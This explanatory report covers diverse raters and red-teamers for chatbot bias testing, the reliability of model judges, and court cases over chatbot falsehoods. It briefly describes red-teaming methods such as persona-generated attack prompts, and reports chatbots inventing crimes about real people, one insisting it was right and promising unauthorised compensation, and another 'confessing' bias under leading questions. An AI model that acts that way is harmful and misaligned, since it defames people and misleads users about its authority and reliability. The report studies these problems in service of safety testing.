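The groups differ more clearly when they judge answers that someone else provoked. In STAR, two raters read each conversation and marked on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. The table shows how often raters said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

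| Rule | Raters from the target group | Other raters | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | Yes |

The paper's text gives 30% for the last figure in the third column, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The combined 39% is also odd, because a combined figure cannot be lower than both groups' figures. The gap for hate speech is large enough to remain despite such problems, but the gap for stereotypes is small and could be due to chance.

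The raters' written reasons suggest that the groups were also looking for different things. Raters from the target group were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot didn't challenge it. They also seemed more willing to excuse an answer with a disclaimer. A company that replaced all its raters with members of the target group might therefore gain some complaints but lose others.

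More complaints do not necessarily mean better detection, because there is no independent test of whether a joke is demeaning. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult is aimed at have the best claim to judge it. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but the 45% figure cannot prove it.

Raters' backgrounds matter in other studies too. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Homan and Taylor, 2022) reported that people from different regions gave significantly different safety ratings to the same kind of chatbot conversations. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, on average. But the differences can be modest. When *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful they found such images on a scale from 0 to 4, the averages for different groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.20. When people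 guessed how harmful others would find the images, the range was narrower, from 1.15 to 1.36.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate the effect of culture from those of age, gender and ethnicity. Out of 1,062 candidate papers, they found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted the raters into the cultural zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which researchers also use to place chatbots. They then modeled each rating as a sum of several parts, including the item's severity, the individual rater's strictness and the effects of the rater's demographics.

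Adding the cultural zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, even after the model accounted for demographics. But on average it explained less than 5% of the remaining variation between raters. Two people from the same culture can easily disagree more than two people from different ones, so a company can't learn what Nigerians in general think by hiring one Nigerian rater.

A small average effect can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into quarters and looked for items that people from exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. A company that left those raters out would label the item safe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were of this kind. In three datasets, most of these items were ones that only raters from countries with traditional and survival values would probably call unsafe. Those countries lie on the opposite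 side of the map from most chatbots.

Their calculation starts by assuming that any level of disapproval in a quarter is equally likely, and then updates this with the raters' votes. For example, all five raters from one quarter objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, and none of the eight from another did. The probability that most people in the first quarter would object is then 98.4%, and in the second it is 0.2%. The item's score is the probability that only the first quarter objects:

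0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98

An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5. The comment about the Church passes easily, but an item can pass with much less support because the method accepts as few as three raters from a quarter. If two out of three object in one quarter and none out of three in another, the score is 0.69 × 0.94 = 0.64, so two people's votes are enough. The share of items counted as sensitive depends heavily on the cut-off, and falls to about 3% with a stricter one of 0.7.

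### Whether diverse developers make fewer errors

Campaigners sometimes argue that chatbots are biased because the people who build them are too alike. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this idea with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of facts found in a job application. The researchers knew the real scores, so they could measure the programs' errors for 20,000 people. They also tested whether changing only the gender in an application changed the prediction.

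The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers who were randomly assigned data that represented the population properly wrote less biased programs. About a third of this improvement came from the engineers working harder when they had better data.

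The experiment is old and concerned prediction programs, not chatbots. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so it could have missed a real difference for those groups. Still, it was randomised, had hundreds of participants and measured error objectively, and no one has offered evidence as strong for the opposite view. A company that wants a less biased product would probably do better to improve its data first.

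But two male engineers' programs tended to be wrong about the same people, so averaging their predictions did little to cancel the errors. Averaging a man's program with a woman's worked better, because the women's programs were about as accurate as the men's but were wrong about different people.

### Why similar testers miss the same faults

The same reasoning applies to testers. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 faults and each of two testers misses 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the second tester misses 30% of the 300 faults the first one missed, leaving 90 faults, or 9%, that neither finds.

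Testers with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things. If m is the share that each tester misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The similar pair misses more than twice as many faults as the independent pair, although all four testers are equally good.

| Correlation between the testers' misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
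|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 195 |
| 1 | 300 |

A different perspective can even make up for less skill. If the first tester misses 30% of faults and an independent colleague misses 60%, together they miss 18%, slightly fewer than the two similar experts miss. This is a stronger argument for mixed teams than the claim that members of some groups are better testers, because it holds even if every group is equally good.

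How far it applies to chatbots is uncertain. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and none of the studies of chatbot testers measured the actual correlation. Complete independence is unrealistic, since some faults are hard for anyone to find. Two testers of different races who went to the same university and read the same papers on AI safety might have quite similar blind spots.

Mixed teams also raise more false alarms if a company accepts every complaint. Suppose each tester wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. A pair with independent errors will flag 19% of them, while a pair whose errors correlate at 0.5 will flag 14.5%. Somebody has to separate the real faults from the false alarms, as Singapore's annotators did when they rejected about four in ten submissions. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project and wished it had more than one annotator for each regional language.

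### Using AI in place of human testers

Human testing is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use language models to write test prompts and judge the answers. If a model could imitate people from many cultures, a company could get diverse testing without hiring a diverse team.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, had a model write test prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist. These prompts provoked more failures than a leading automated method without personas, and they stayed varied. The researchers say the personas only approximate real human perspectives, and they then built a tool that lets human testers write their own personas. An earlier version, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), did better with expert personas than with ordinary-user ones.

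Automated testers can also become repetitive. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or successful ones, but rarely both. Their method rewards a model for trying new attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) still describes attacks narrowing as training goes on. An automated tester can use only the prejudices it has learned about, so it may be weakest on the local ones that Singapore's experts supplied.

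Models do better as judges in some settings. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and human raters agreed on whether an answer contained a stereotype with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.87, so the model was close to human level. However, both humans helped write the paper and may have shared the same idea of a stereotype. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators to check GPT-4o's safety judgements in South Asian languages, and agreement was lower, at about 0.64.

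Automated judging can be much less reliable in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, which compared a model's judgements with human ones in ten languages. The exercise covered crime, privacy and similar risks, not cultural bias. The model and the humans disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a company cannot assume that automated judging works in every language that does.

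Disagreements arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The automated judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. STAR's out-group raters made similar allowances for disclaimers, which suggests that an automated judge may repeat the oversights of a company's existing raters.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five automated judges with representatives of five African communities, who scored how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. For Luo stories, the judges' scores closely followed the representatives', with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. For Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives' average of 24.5.

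The Xichangana representatives also disagreed a great deal among themselves, so their average is an unreliable standard. But human disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. The amaXhosa representatives agreed with one another about as much as the Luo ones did, yet four of the five judges had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.33 with them.

Adding a second automated judge from another company may not help much. *StereoTales* (2026) compared models' ratings of stereotypes with those of 247 people in the United Kingdom. Models from American, European and Chinese companies all underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, income, religion and political views, among others. Because their misses are correlated, judges from all three regions may all fail to flag the same insult about poor people.

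Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how raters from each quarter of the cultural map would vote. On the only tested dataset that covered all four quarters, the models did not reliably beat a program that called everything unsafe. They were more useful for picking out items on which cultures were likely to disagree. A model would miss some of these items, but a company could get more from a small budget for human raters by sending them the ones it found.

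*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that models can sometimes estimate a group's average judgement well. It also warns that they may misjudge marginalised groups, and recommends regular checks by people. A company can make such checks too easy by comparing a model with careless annotators. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model may then appear good enough to replace human annotators. Anyone who claims that a model can replace them should therefore publish who the human annotators were and how well they agreed.

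### Identity, language and expertise

Many of the benefits that people credit to diverse identities may come from knowledge that outsiders could also have. In Singapore, a Thai team asked a model about the idiom "old chicken, mother snakehead fish", which describes someone whom experience has made clever. The team deliberately told the model that the idiom was an insult to stubborn older women, and the model repeated the false meaning. A tester needs very good Thai to catch this mistake, but does not have to be an older woman or even be from Thailand.

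Professional knowledge matters as well. STAR sent conversations about medicine to medical professionals and those about public affairs to fact-checkers, whatever their background. Working with outside experts seems to be uncommon. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work on red teaming, none of whom reported working on it with experts from outside computer science. One of them thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists. A team without such experts might gain more by hiring a linguist than by hiring another engineer from a different ethnic group.

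Local experts can also be wrong. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested looking in cities in Bihar, and somebody flagged the answer for excluding other regions. IMDA thought the complaint might be unwarranted because many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

None of the studies separates the effect of testers' identity from the effects of their language and expertise. That may not matter for most purposes, because the easiest way to find someone who knows the prejudices against Korea's regional universities is to ask a person who attended one, but it matters more when a government writes a rule. A rule requiring fluent testers for every language a chatbot officially supports would be easy to check, and the evidence from Singapore and from the joint exercise supports it reasonably well. A rule requiring testers to match the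 demographics of users would have less evidence behind it and, in the United States, would face much more political opposition.

A rater's identity matters more for judging whether an answer is offensive, because a fluent outsider may know that a phrase is an insult without knowing how much it hurts. *From Fallback to Frontline* argues that some decisions need the direct participation of the communities they affect, even if a model could estimate their views accurately. These are reasons to include members of the affected group among the raters, whether or not they are better at provoking failures.

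### What happens to the findings

Testing improves a chatbot only if the developer acts on the results. IMDA recommended, but did not require, that developers use more representative data, tell users which languages a model handles badly, and pay for audits by people with the right linguistic skills. It also planned to turn the testers' prompts into benchmarks so that others could check later models for the same faults.

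In IMDA's next challenge, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The challenge therefore could not show whether the developers had corrected the stereotypes that the first group found.

Advice alone may not be enough, even for developers who want to improve. Cowgill and colleagues gave some engineers a plain-language guide to correcting unrepresentative data. Those who understood and used the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. As a group, the engineers given the guide wrote worse programs than those who received only a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by making their errors less erratic, not by removing bias. If most engineers don't follow a guide written for them, a team facing a release deadline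 may also pay little attention to a list of offensive answers in Thai.

Testing can distress the testers whether or not anyone uses their work, so a developer that is free to ignore the results is asking a great deal of them. In the Korean study, distress rose sharply during the 45 minutes, and participants came away feeling that others see their group less favourably. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers had screened out applicants who seemed at risk, but they recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 testers because of how badly they reacted. Most participants were still glad to have taken part. One said that the process had hurt, but that such wounds had to accumulate if AI was to become more ethical.

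## Who is liable when a chatbot states a falsehood

People have sued over false AI answers in the United States, Canada, Germany and China, and judges have mostly had to apply laws older than chatbots. Some claimants had relied on a wrong answer, while others objected to false statements about them that an AI system had shown to other people. The difference matters because a user can read a warning and accept the risk of a mistake, but the person the mistake describes has not agreed to that risk.

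### Why Mark Walters lost to OpenAI

Defamation law protects a person's reputation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about him to somebody else, and was at least careless about the truth. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public figures have had to meet a higher standard, proving "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with spite.

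In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. As Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts, ChatGPT wrongly described it as a complaint against Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025 without a trial.

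The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as "actual facts". According to a later judge's summary of the evidence, reprinted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Riehl had agreed to terms that mentioned incorrect output and had seen several other warnings. ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional responses" before, and had told him that it could not provide the information he wanted. Riehl admitted that he did not believe the story, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), and Walters could not point to any damage.

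Malice was also at issue. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure. Walters argued that OpenAI had been reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. But the court wanted evidence about this particular answer, and Walters had none that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false.

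That standard favors developers, whose staff can hardly know that a particular answer is false unless someone has already complained about the same claim. Walters's lawyers called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story after admitting it may be untrue (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). The comparison is good except that Riehl did not believe ChatGPT, while people often half believe a gossip.

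### Falsehoods that continue after a complaint

Later claimants have tried to show that the company knew about the falsehood, which Walters lacked the evidence to do. They told the company about the falsehood, then recorded that the chatbot kept repeating it.

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene says that in May 2025 people who searched Google for his net worth saw an AI Overview stating that he was serving life for murdering three women. The system had probably confused him with Hall. It cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

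On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Illinois, let Keene's case go forward on three of four statements. The fourth, that Keene had a conviction for drug trafficking, is much closer to his real history. Google relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought the situations were too different. Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and received many signs that it was unreliable. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants a fact, and a link to Wikipedia gives them less reason to look further. Google also pointed to its warning that AI Overviews "may include mistakes", but Durkin set this aside for now because the parties dispute whether the warning appeared.

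Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received a private apology, but that in June 2026 an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence, and in late September another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. His main argument is that Google failed to act for 17 months after he first complained. These claims are still allegations.

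Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, accuses Google of defaming him on purpose. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including claims that he had committed sexual assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

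Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI system. He says it generated responses stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that, on his own account, routinely made things up. Adams allowed both claims because a Delaware court asks at this stage only whether an allegation could possibly be true. The page for Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) calls the theory of malice "sensational", as Adams did.

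The evidence probably does not support these supposed confessions. A language model may well admit to bias in response to a leading question, even when there is nothing to admit. The model also could not count other people's conversations unless Google had given it access to the records.

The two letters Google's legal department received from Starbuck could matter more. They were dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If they identified the same accusations, and the people who could have stopped those accusations did nothing, a jury might find Google reckless. Adams could not tell, because neither side has given the court the letters. Starbuck must also show that the individuals responsible for the output acted with malice, which is hard when large teams build and run the system. Adams was willing to assume for now that those individuals might include Google's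 lawyers.

Google told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard, an older chatbot whose problems it had addressed in 2023. It added that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading" (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). That would be a good defence if Starbuck were the only person who had seen the accusations, because a statement made only to its subject does not count as publication. He says two people asked him about things Google's AI had told them, but he has not yet identified those people. Delaware law does not require him to prove that they believed what they were told.

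Walters's case survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, according to his brief, which Law360 (2025) hosts, but he lost 16 months later. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported in late 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

The law professor Eugene Volokh keeps a count of these suits, and in June 2026 he added the eighth and ninth in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Both were filed by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, but it never decided the fraud allegations, and he settled without admitting them. Grybniak says Gemini and Grok nevertheless told users that courts had held him responsible for deception or securities fraud, and that they continued after he complained. Newspapers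 regularly face claims like this. Such errors are harder to catch than a wholly invented crime, because a user who looks Grybniak up will find a real case with real accusations.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the best evidence of harm. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. There was no such lawsuit. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will have to show only that Google was careless.

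### Munich treats the summary as Google's own statement

Two Munich publishers had an easier case to make under German law. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a company in Germany can get an injunction against anyone who spreads false factual claims about it. The company does not have to prove actual malice.

PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the case in detail. In January 2026 someone searched Google for one publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche*, German for a fraud scheme. The AI Overview stated that the company was known for disreputable practices, described the supposed scheme and advised readers what to do about it. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and directed them to an online form, which they completed.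 Eight days after the letter, a search still produced much the same accusations.

On 28 May the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making the claims, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It regarded the AI Overview as Google's own statement. The system had combined material from several websites under its own headings and linked the publishers to other companies in ways that none of the cited pages did. Google alone controlled the algorithms that produced the text.

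Google asked the court for the protection that EU law gives hosts of other people's material, or at least to be treated as a search engine, which must act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The judges answered that a company is not a passive host of text that its own system generates. German courts are lenient with search engines because people could hardly use the web without them, but the judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews. Google had also failed to act on two notices.

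The court worried that Google's approach might leave nobody responsible. The publishers could not sue the cited websites for a claim those websites never made. If Google also escaped liability whenever a falsehood was not obvious, the publishers would have no remedy. This reasoning seems right, and it applies equally to a chatbot that invents a criminal accusation.

Google's source links and "AI-generated" label did not protect it from liability either. German media law takes account of people who read only the front page, so a newspaper cannot excuse a false headline by printing the truth further inside. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites studies in which barely 1% of users clicked a source in an AI Overview.

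According to Security Management, the court also ruled that AI Overviews don't get the free speech protection given to a person's opinions, because an algorithm produces them. Google is therefore responsible for the overviews as their speaker but can't defend them as protected opinion. The digital rights groups that oppose the FTC's accuracy policy take nearly the opposite view of American law, regarding the training of a chatbot as a form of expression.

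Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. The theory may not last, because it rests on a preliminary order from a regional court and Google has said it will appeal. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had already accepted that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but it rejected a claim by surgeons because the text they complained about was accurate when read in full.

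### The Hangzhou court asks whether the company was careful

A user's own claim is different, as a Chinese case from the same period illustrates. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a man surnamed Liang who was looking up universities for his sibling in June 2025 when a chatbot gave him the wrong location for a campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

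Liang lost on three grounds, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), which draws on the court's published summary. The first was that the chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person in China and cannot make a binding promise. The chatbot was also not the company's agent, and nobody at the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that Liang could not reasonably have relied on such an offer, given how uncertain AI output is.

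Next, the court decided that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so strict liability for defective products did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. The judges reasoned that chatbots lack standard, stable qualities that an inspector can check. They also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation.

Finally, the court found that the company had taken reasonable care. Chinese rules require developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but do not require every answer to be right. A developer must warn users clearly about the system's limits and use standard industry safeguards. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required government security assessment and shown the court several layers of safeguards. In any case, Liang had suffered no actual harm.

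The court would demand more from a chatbot that gives medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship. It also said that the standard of care should change as the technology does. That is sensible, but if the standard is based on normal industry practice and every developer trains its models for benchmarks that reward guessing, a court may accept guessing as normal and find no single company at fault.

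The finding about quality also looks weaker now that independent testers compare models' error rates, though no test yet establishes how many errors make a chatbot defective.

Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, compares the Hangzhou case with a German case, a second Chinese case and *Walters*, and concludes that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing hallucinations. This is true to the extent that judges now examine a company's warnings and safeguards, but the companies won both the Hangzhou case and *Walters*.

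In May 2026, China Daily covered a different Chinese dispute, about a writing tool whose paid memberships cost 40 to 168 yuan. A commentator named Zhang drew a broader lesson from the ruling in that case, that providers have duties at every stage, including prohibiting the use of their tools to publish false information. A company that profits from generating text for publication may find it harder to claim that a warning was enough.

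### Correcting a person's record

European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate (GDPR, Article 5(1)(d)), and people can have false data about themselves corrected. This applies even if there was no malice and no reader believed the falsehood. People can complain to a regulator, which can investigate and impose a fine.

The privacy group noyb has used this route twice against OpenAI. Its April 2024 complaint was that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the second, much more serious complaint. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town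 and the correct number and sex of his children.

The wrong birthday would probably fail as defamation, because it does not damage anyone's reputation. Holmen might also struggle, since he obtained the story himself and would have to show that someone else had received it. Neither problem matters under the accuracy principle. noyb has asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to consider a fine, which would not compensate Holmen.

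OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. noyb argues that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply. A task force of European data protection authorities agreed that such warnings are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

OpenAI's reply about blocking reflects a real technical problem, because a language model has no entry for a person's birthday that the company could find and correct, as it could in a customer database. A filter can stop the wrong date from reaching users, but the model may still produce it in answer to a differently worded question. noyb objects that the law covers data inside the company's systems too, and says that only retraining the whole model could guarantee removal.

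Even retraining might not be enough. ChatGPT probably made up the murder story around a few real details rather than learning it from a document, and a new model could make up another, even from accurate text. A rule requiring the company to prevent false answers may therefore help people like Holmen more than a right to erase data that may never have existed as a record.

### Companies that give customers a chatbot

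A company that deploys a chatbot has a weaker defense, because the chatbot usually answers questions about the company's own business. The leading case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

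Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay. Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly told him something untrue, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

Moffatt and Liang both went to court over something a chatbot had wrongly promised, but only Moffatt won. He had asked the chatbot on an airline's website about fares and bought a ticket because of the answer. Liang had asked a general chatbot about a university and then received a bizarre offer from it. He had no reason to think any employee had approved the offer, and he lost nothing by it. The two decisions are therefore compatible, even though the Hangzhou court's was much more favorable to the company. A case about a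 shop's website chatbot that invented a refund policy would be closer to *Moffatt*.

Platforms may also lose some of the protection US law usually gives them from liability for what their users post. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, a case about online advertising in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling also came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. But if judges accept the theory, a company that adds AI-written summaries to its users' posts will take on a new legal risk.

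### What a warning can do

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia and the developer in Hangzhou but did not help in Munich, and their effect in the cases of Keene and Starbuck is undecided. Much of their effect depends on whom they are supposed to protect. Liang saw the notices and could have checked the campus on the university's website. Wolf River could not check anything on its customers' behalf, and a customer who sees a warning may still decide that another solar company is safer.

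A general warning gives readers very little information because it is the same on true answers and false ones. In OpenAI's test on real conversations, gpt-5-thinking gave roughly 19 good answers for every bad one. A user with that experience has good reason to believe the next answer, despite the notice at the bottom of the screen. A warning that appeared only when the system had found no good source would be much more useful, and would better justify excusing the company from liability.

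Better models weaken the argument that won *Walters*. As chatbots become more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to believe them, and developers will find it harder to argue that nobody should have taken an answer as fact. But accuracy also makes actual malice harder to prove, because the company has less reason to expect any particular answer to be false. Judges may be more willing to accept that a reader could reasonably believe a false answer about a public figure, but less willing to find actual malice unless that person had complained beforehand.

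### Fault, strict liability and the cases they would change

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells several people that a plumber was convicted of theft, and some of them hire someone else. The plumber's legal position would depend heavily on which law applied.

| Rule | What he must prove besides the falsehood | Effect of a general warning | What he could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation, private person | Someone else received it, and the company was at least careless | May defeat the claim if no reasonable reader would believe the answer | Damages |
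| US defamation, public figure | Someone else received it, and the company knew it was false or was reckless | The same, and it may also count against malice | Damages |
| German injunction | The company spread it | None, according to the Munich court | An order to stop, backed by fines |
| GDPR complaint | It is personal data about him | Not enough to meet the accuracy principle | An order to correct or erase; any fine goes to the state |
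| Fault, as in Hangzhou | The company failed to take reasonable care, and he suffered actual harm | Counts as part of reasonable care | Damages |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | The chatbot caused him an injury that the bill covers | Reasonable care is no defence | Damages, if the bill protects people who are not users |

Under the German rule, the plumber could get an injunction, which would stop the falsehood fastest but would not compensate him for the jobs he lost. Under the American rules, he could win damages, but the case may last years. As a private person he would not have to meet the malice test, but he would have to find customers willing to testify about what the chatbot told them.

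Strict liability would change fewer results than its supporters and opponents suggest. Walters and Liang would probably have lost under it too, because neither could show that the false answer had harmed him. Strict liability matters most when a company took every normal precaution and somebody was hurt anyway, such as a patient who followed wrong advice about a drug. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, the patient would bear that loss unless the company had failed to meet the court's higher standard for medical services. Under the People-First bill and New Jersey's A5607, the provider would pay.

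The case for strict liability is stronger for injuries of that kind, since it spares the patient and the court a long inquiry into the company's training methods. The choice is harder for damage to reputation. If a developer had to pay for every false statement about a person, the cheapest precaution would be to stop answering questions about people, including true and important answers about politicians. Requiring developers to act quickly once someone reports a specific falsehood would be a reasonable compromise for public figures. Private people have a good claim to more protection, since most will never learn what a chatbot has told others about them and so cannot report it.

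Governments can also sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Tech Policy Press reported that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

### Whether lawsuits have changed any chatbot

There is little evidence that litigation improves chatbots. In the clearest improvement for any of these claimants, ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer after OpenAI gave it the ability to search the web for information about people. But noyb reported this change in the same announcement as its complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused it. OpenAI also had many commercial reasons to add search.

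Meta settled an earlier lawsuit by Starbuck in August 2025 and hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. Nobody has published measurements showing that the chatbot became more accurate after the settlement, about Starbuck or anyone else. His advice could also move the chatbot's answers towards his own politics.

Other claimants say that complaints made little difference. Keene reports that false statements appeared 16 months after his first complaint, and the Munich court found that Google's system repeated the accusations after formal notice. Some errors may have been fixed, however. Keene does not include the false claim that he had murdered three women among the statements he dates to 2026, but he may not have seen it again.

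The Munich injunction gives Google a stronger reason to act, because each repetition could now cost up to €250,000. The easiest way to comply would be to show no AI Overview when someone searches for the two publishers, but that wouldn't protect other companies that the system confuses with a fraud.

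## Can the law require both fairness and accuracy?

Laws on AI bias mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, while laws on false statements mostly concern the content of the statements. A legislator who wants chatbots to be both fair and accurate has to combine the two kinds of rule, and the FTC argues that they already conflict in Colorado.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

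Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024. Its central requirement was a duty of reasonable care for companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

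| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 30 June 2026 (repealed first) | 1 January 2027 |
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI | Technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | Annual | None |

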